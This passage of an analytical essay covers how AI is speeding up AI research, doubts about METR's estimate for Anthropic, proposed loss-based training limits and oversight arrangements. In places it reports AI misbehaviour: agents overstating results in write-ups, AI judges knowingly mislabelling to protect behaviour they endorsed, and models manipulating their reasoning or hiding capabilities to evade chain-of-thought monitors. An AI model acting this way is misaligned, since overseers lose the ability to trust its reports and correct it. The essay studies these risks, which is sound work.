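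OpenAI's loss record suggests how large the acceleration could be. The errors in Hoffmann's constants went unnoticed for about two years. In that time, loss would fall by 0.04 at the rate Cotra and Denain estimated for the period before February 2026, and by 0.31 at the rate they estimated for the period since. The second figure is about twice the drop from GPT-4 to the model that produced groundbreaking mathematics. gw argues that some of the new rate could come from a backlog of delayed improvements, so it may not last.

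### How much AI speeds up AI research

The lead time will keep shrinking if AI helps to build better AI. The most detailed outside evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them.

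Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the main measurement, have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests the last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

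Public releases alone would have given weaker evidence of acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that they could reflect a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, rather than a lasting change of pace. The steeper trend becomes clear only when the scores of unreleased models are included. Outsiders who estimate lead time from public models may therefore think they have more time than they do.

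METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the contributions simply add up, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though it thinks other factors influenced the speed-up in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

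The speed of future progress depends heavily on whether the acceleration compounds. If the pace stayed at twice the old one, each two years' worth of progress would take 12 months. If the pace instead doubled again after each such portion, successive portions would take 12, 6, 3 months and so on, and together they would never take more than 24 months. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that a naive extrapolation with compounding implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, which is less than METR found.

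### Doubts about the estimate

If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's faster progress is a one-time gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, not the result of AI assistance. METR's finding about training compute does not rule this out, since a company can move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without its total growing any faster. METR did see internal measures of reinforcement learning, but outsiders can't judge whether those measures rule it out. Scores from 2027 should help to distinguish the two explanations, because a one-time gain would leave Anthropic on a faster but straight trend, while growing help from AI should make the trend bend upwards again.

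dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the data well. dprkay's own guess is that the speed-up was about 1.5 times for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently. A new model should take a while to affect research, because training runs take time and researchers have to learn how to use it. Two of the eleven Anthropic researchers whom METR quotes mentioned hiring as a major factor, and one preferred an explanation that has nothing to do with AI and that Anthropic redacted.

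OpenAI's data raise another doubt. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, interprets them as showing that OpenAI researchers' use of AI coding tools grew about tenfold after July and the code changed per person grew about eightfold, but the number of experiments per researcher almost levelled off. If progress depends mainly on experiments, which need computing power as well as code, much of the extra activity may add little. But researchers could also be choosing better experiments, which a count would not show.

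In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe Epoch AI's test of whether AI can do the inventive part of the research alone. Agents had to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper the models had never seen. In that technique, devised by humans and called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model teaches itself using its previous mistakes. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the technique's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated their results.

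This is compatible with METR's finding, because METR measured people working with AI and Epoch AI measured AI working alone. A company could double its pace by having agents write code and run experiments while people supply the ideas. The test also covers only one invention, and it is less suited to the newest models, which may have read about the method in training. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better but did not fully match it.

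### Whether AI could speed up the search for regularities

AI that accelerates research on capabilities might also help researchers establish regularities sooner. In the earlier example, suppose that researchers spend 4 of the 14 months waiting for a new generation of models and the other 10 on work that agents could do ten times faster. With agents doing that work, E would fall to 5 months, and at double the old pace of progress the lead time would rise from 4 months to 13. Even faster agents couldn't reduce E below the 4 months of waiting.

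AI agents seem best suited to the repetitive parts of this research. A study of how hard a failure is to correct may need hundreds of training runs on models of many sizes, and agents can repeat it on every new model family. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents found remedies for ten failures, but they worked on problems that people had already defined and could score. Noticing an unknown pattern is more like the open-ended task that Epoch AI set, which agents did badly.

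Agents would also produce many false discoveries. Suppose they propose 1,000 patterns, of which 20 are real, and a test accepts 80% of real patterns and 5% of spurious ones. It would accept 16 real patterns and 49 spurious ones, so about three-quarters of the apparent discoveries would be wrong. A second test on different models would leave about 13 real patterns and 2 or 3 spurious ones, but only if its errors were independent of the first test's. If the same agents design both tests and repeat the same mistake, many spurious patterns will survive.

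People can check a precise regularity that an AI has found without trusting the AI. If the regularity predicts that a new model will give false answers 12% of the time, they can question the model and count its false answers, much as they can check a machine-written proof without following the argument. But this works only where people can recognise a false answer. Where they can't, they would need an AI judge, and some Claude-based judges have knowingly given wrong labels to protect behaviour they endorsed. An agent's overstated write-up is then much harder to catch than in Epoch AI's test, where a benchmark measured the true gain.

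Safety research may also not get an equal share of the speed-up. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached a conclusion. If agents double the pace of capabilities research but don't speed up the search for regularities, researchers will have less time to find regularities before safety depends on them.

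### A theory that may need stronger AI

A theory of how machine intelligence generalises might let researchers run fewer tests on each new generation of models. But in *An Alien Mind* (September 2026), Pachocki thinks such a theory is unlikely soon without help from more powerful AI. That makes the problem circular, because developers want the theory in order to predict how a more powerful model will act in unfamiliar situations, and they probably need such a model to develop it. To rely on the model's work, they need to know how it behaves when it does research that people struggle to check, which is one of the things the theory was supposed to tell them.

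The problem may not be entirely circular, because a model could be superhuman at mathematics while still too weak in other respects to overpower anyone. People could test the predictions of a theory it produced, or have a computer check the proofs. Pachocki wants developers to direct automated research at new theories and methods, and to build up safety cases step by step. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Each generation of models would help researchers make the case for the next, and researchers would have to find any errors before they carried over.

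AI that can help with alignment research may not exist early enough. Commenting on Pachocki's essay, Mowshowitz observes that building AI that can do alignment research and building AI that can improve itself look like nearly the same achievement. If so, developers would get help with the theory at about the time they need to have finished it. Pachocki's own examples fit this worry, because he says concrete progress on alignment has generally come with progress in AI. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer, was both a safety method and the key to making assistants useful.

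Pachocki thinks that without a theory, the ability to test alignment methods is arguably more important than the methods themselves. OpenAI's main tool for this is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AIs read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. Pachocki reports that this monitoring is becoming less reliable because models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing anything down. Researchers who rely on monitoring to establish a regularity may therefore lose the tool before the system they are worried about arrives.

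### Limits tied to loss

If research cannot keep up, developers could slow down. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki proposes "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Developers would commit not to pass a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, even if they could build the next system sooner. Pachocki expects that current auditing methods will work less well on models that reach a loss of about 0.70, and that such models will be more aware of tests and training (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

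Kaplan welcomed shared measures and agreed that AI must not improve itself without human oversight, but objected to limits based on loss. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises three objections. First, loss misses what reinforcement learning adds: GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower on Anthropic's capability index. Second, developers could shift the measured loss by changing how they train a model or format the evaluation. Third, a limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Pachocki himself describes one such danger: a model trained hard enough on difficult goals can learn to bend its good principles to reach them.

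Kaplan would combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last two are closer to what people fear, but much harder to measure. A model that is good at evading monitors may also hide that ability in a test, and METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis. By contrast, developers can measure loss to the third decimal place. Choosing what to base a limit on therefore means trading precision against relevance, and a combination of measures would still need a rule for when they conflict.

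Comparing companies is a smaller problem. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokeniser splits text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token of Anthropic's models and would bring them to a common limit sooner. Developers could correct for this by dividing the total loss on a text by the number of characters instead of tokens, but they would also have to measure loss on the same text.

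In the discussion of Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman objects that a limit on trained models would not stop researchers from finding better methods. Suppose a limit holds loss at 0.70 for a year, during which better methods alone would have lowered it by 0.08, about half the recent annual rate. When developers lift the limit, the next model's loss could fall to 0.62, a change as large as that from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The pause would give researchers a year to study existing models but make the next one less like them, which weakens the case for relying on gradual progress. Lorica reports that Anthropic also raised the possibility of companies using the pause to find better training methods.

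Stein-Perlman prefers caps on computing power or delays before deployment, and doubts that anyone will soon know how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. This doubt applies to any pause that ends with a milestone. If the milestone is a new monitoring tool, someone has to show that the tool would work on models beyond the limit, which is the same extrapolation problem as before. Davidmanheim would start with a full stop to all training until developers have agreed on rules.

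### Who would check

Pachocki suggests that third-party auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce safety requirements. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they allocate computing power, how much AI research is done by AI and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams.

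METR could publish the highest-level conclusions of its assessment freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement, and METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the work but did not otherwise pay it. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

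Small differences in wording can matter when a policy depends on a threshold. As Cotra describes Anthropic's policy, one threshold applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic described the speed-up in the public version as "not yet" a factor of 2. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but added that a total above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

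METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In November Cotra judged that Anthropic had crossed the threshold for accelerated progress. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met that threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

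### Acting before the evidence is in

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which an international group of experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes the resulting policy problem as an evidence dilemma. AI develops quickly, while evidence about its risks accumulates slowly. Governments that act early may commit to measures that do not work, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave people exposed to harm.

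Some invented numbers show how the choice depends on lead time. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit, a new type of system has a 10% chance of being unsafe, and an unsafe system without precautions would do 50 units of harm. If the precaution always works, acting now costs 1. If governments wait, there is a probability q that the system arrives before the evidence, with an expected harm of 5. Otherwise the evidence arrives first, and they pay for the precaution only in the 10% of cases that need it. The expected cost of waiting is

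5q + 0.1(1 − q),

which is less than 1 only if q is below about 18%. Faster progress raises q, so it strengthens the argument for acting early.

If an early precaution would work only half the time, because nobody yet knows what to guard against, acting now has an expected loss of 1 + 2.5 = 3.5. If good evidence would later lead to a precaution that always works, waiting is better until q reaches about 69%. Research that improves early precautions can therefore be valuable even if it does not settle whether the system is dangerous.

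Governments and companies can also decide in advance what result would trigger a precaution, so they don't have to agree on it after the result is in. OpenAI's proposed limits and Anthropic's threshold work this way. A trigger based only on observed acceleration uses up lead time while people collect and dispute the data. One that includes expected acceleration can take effect sooner, but it relies on forecasts, and many forecasters underestimated the speed-up of 2026.
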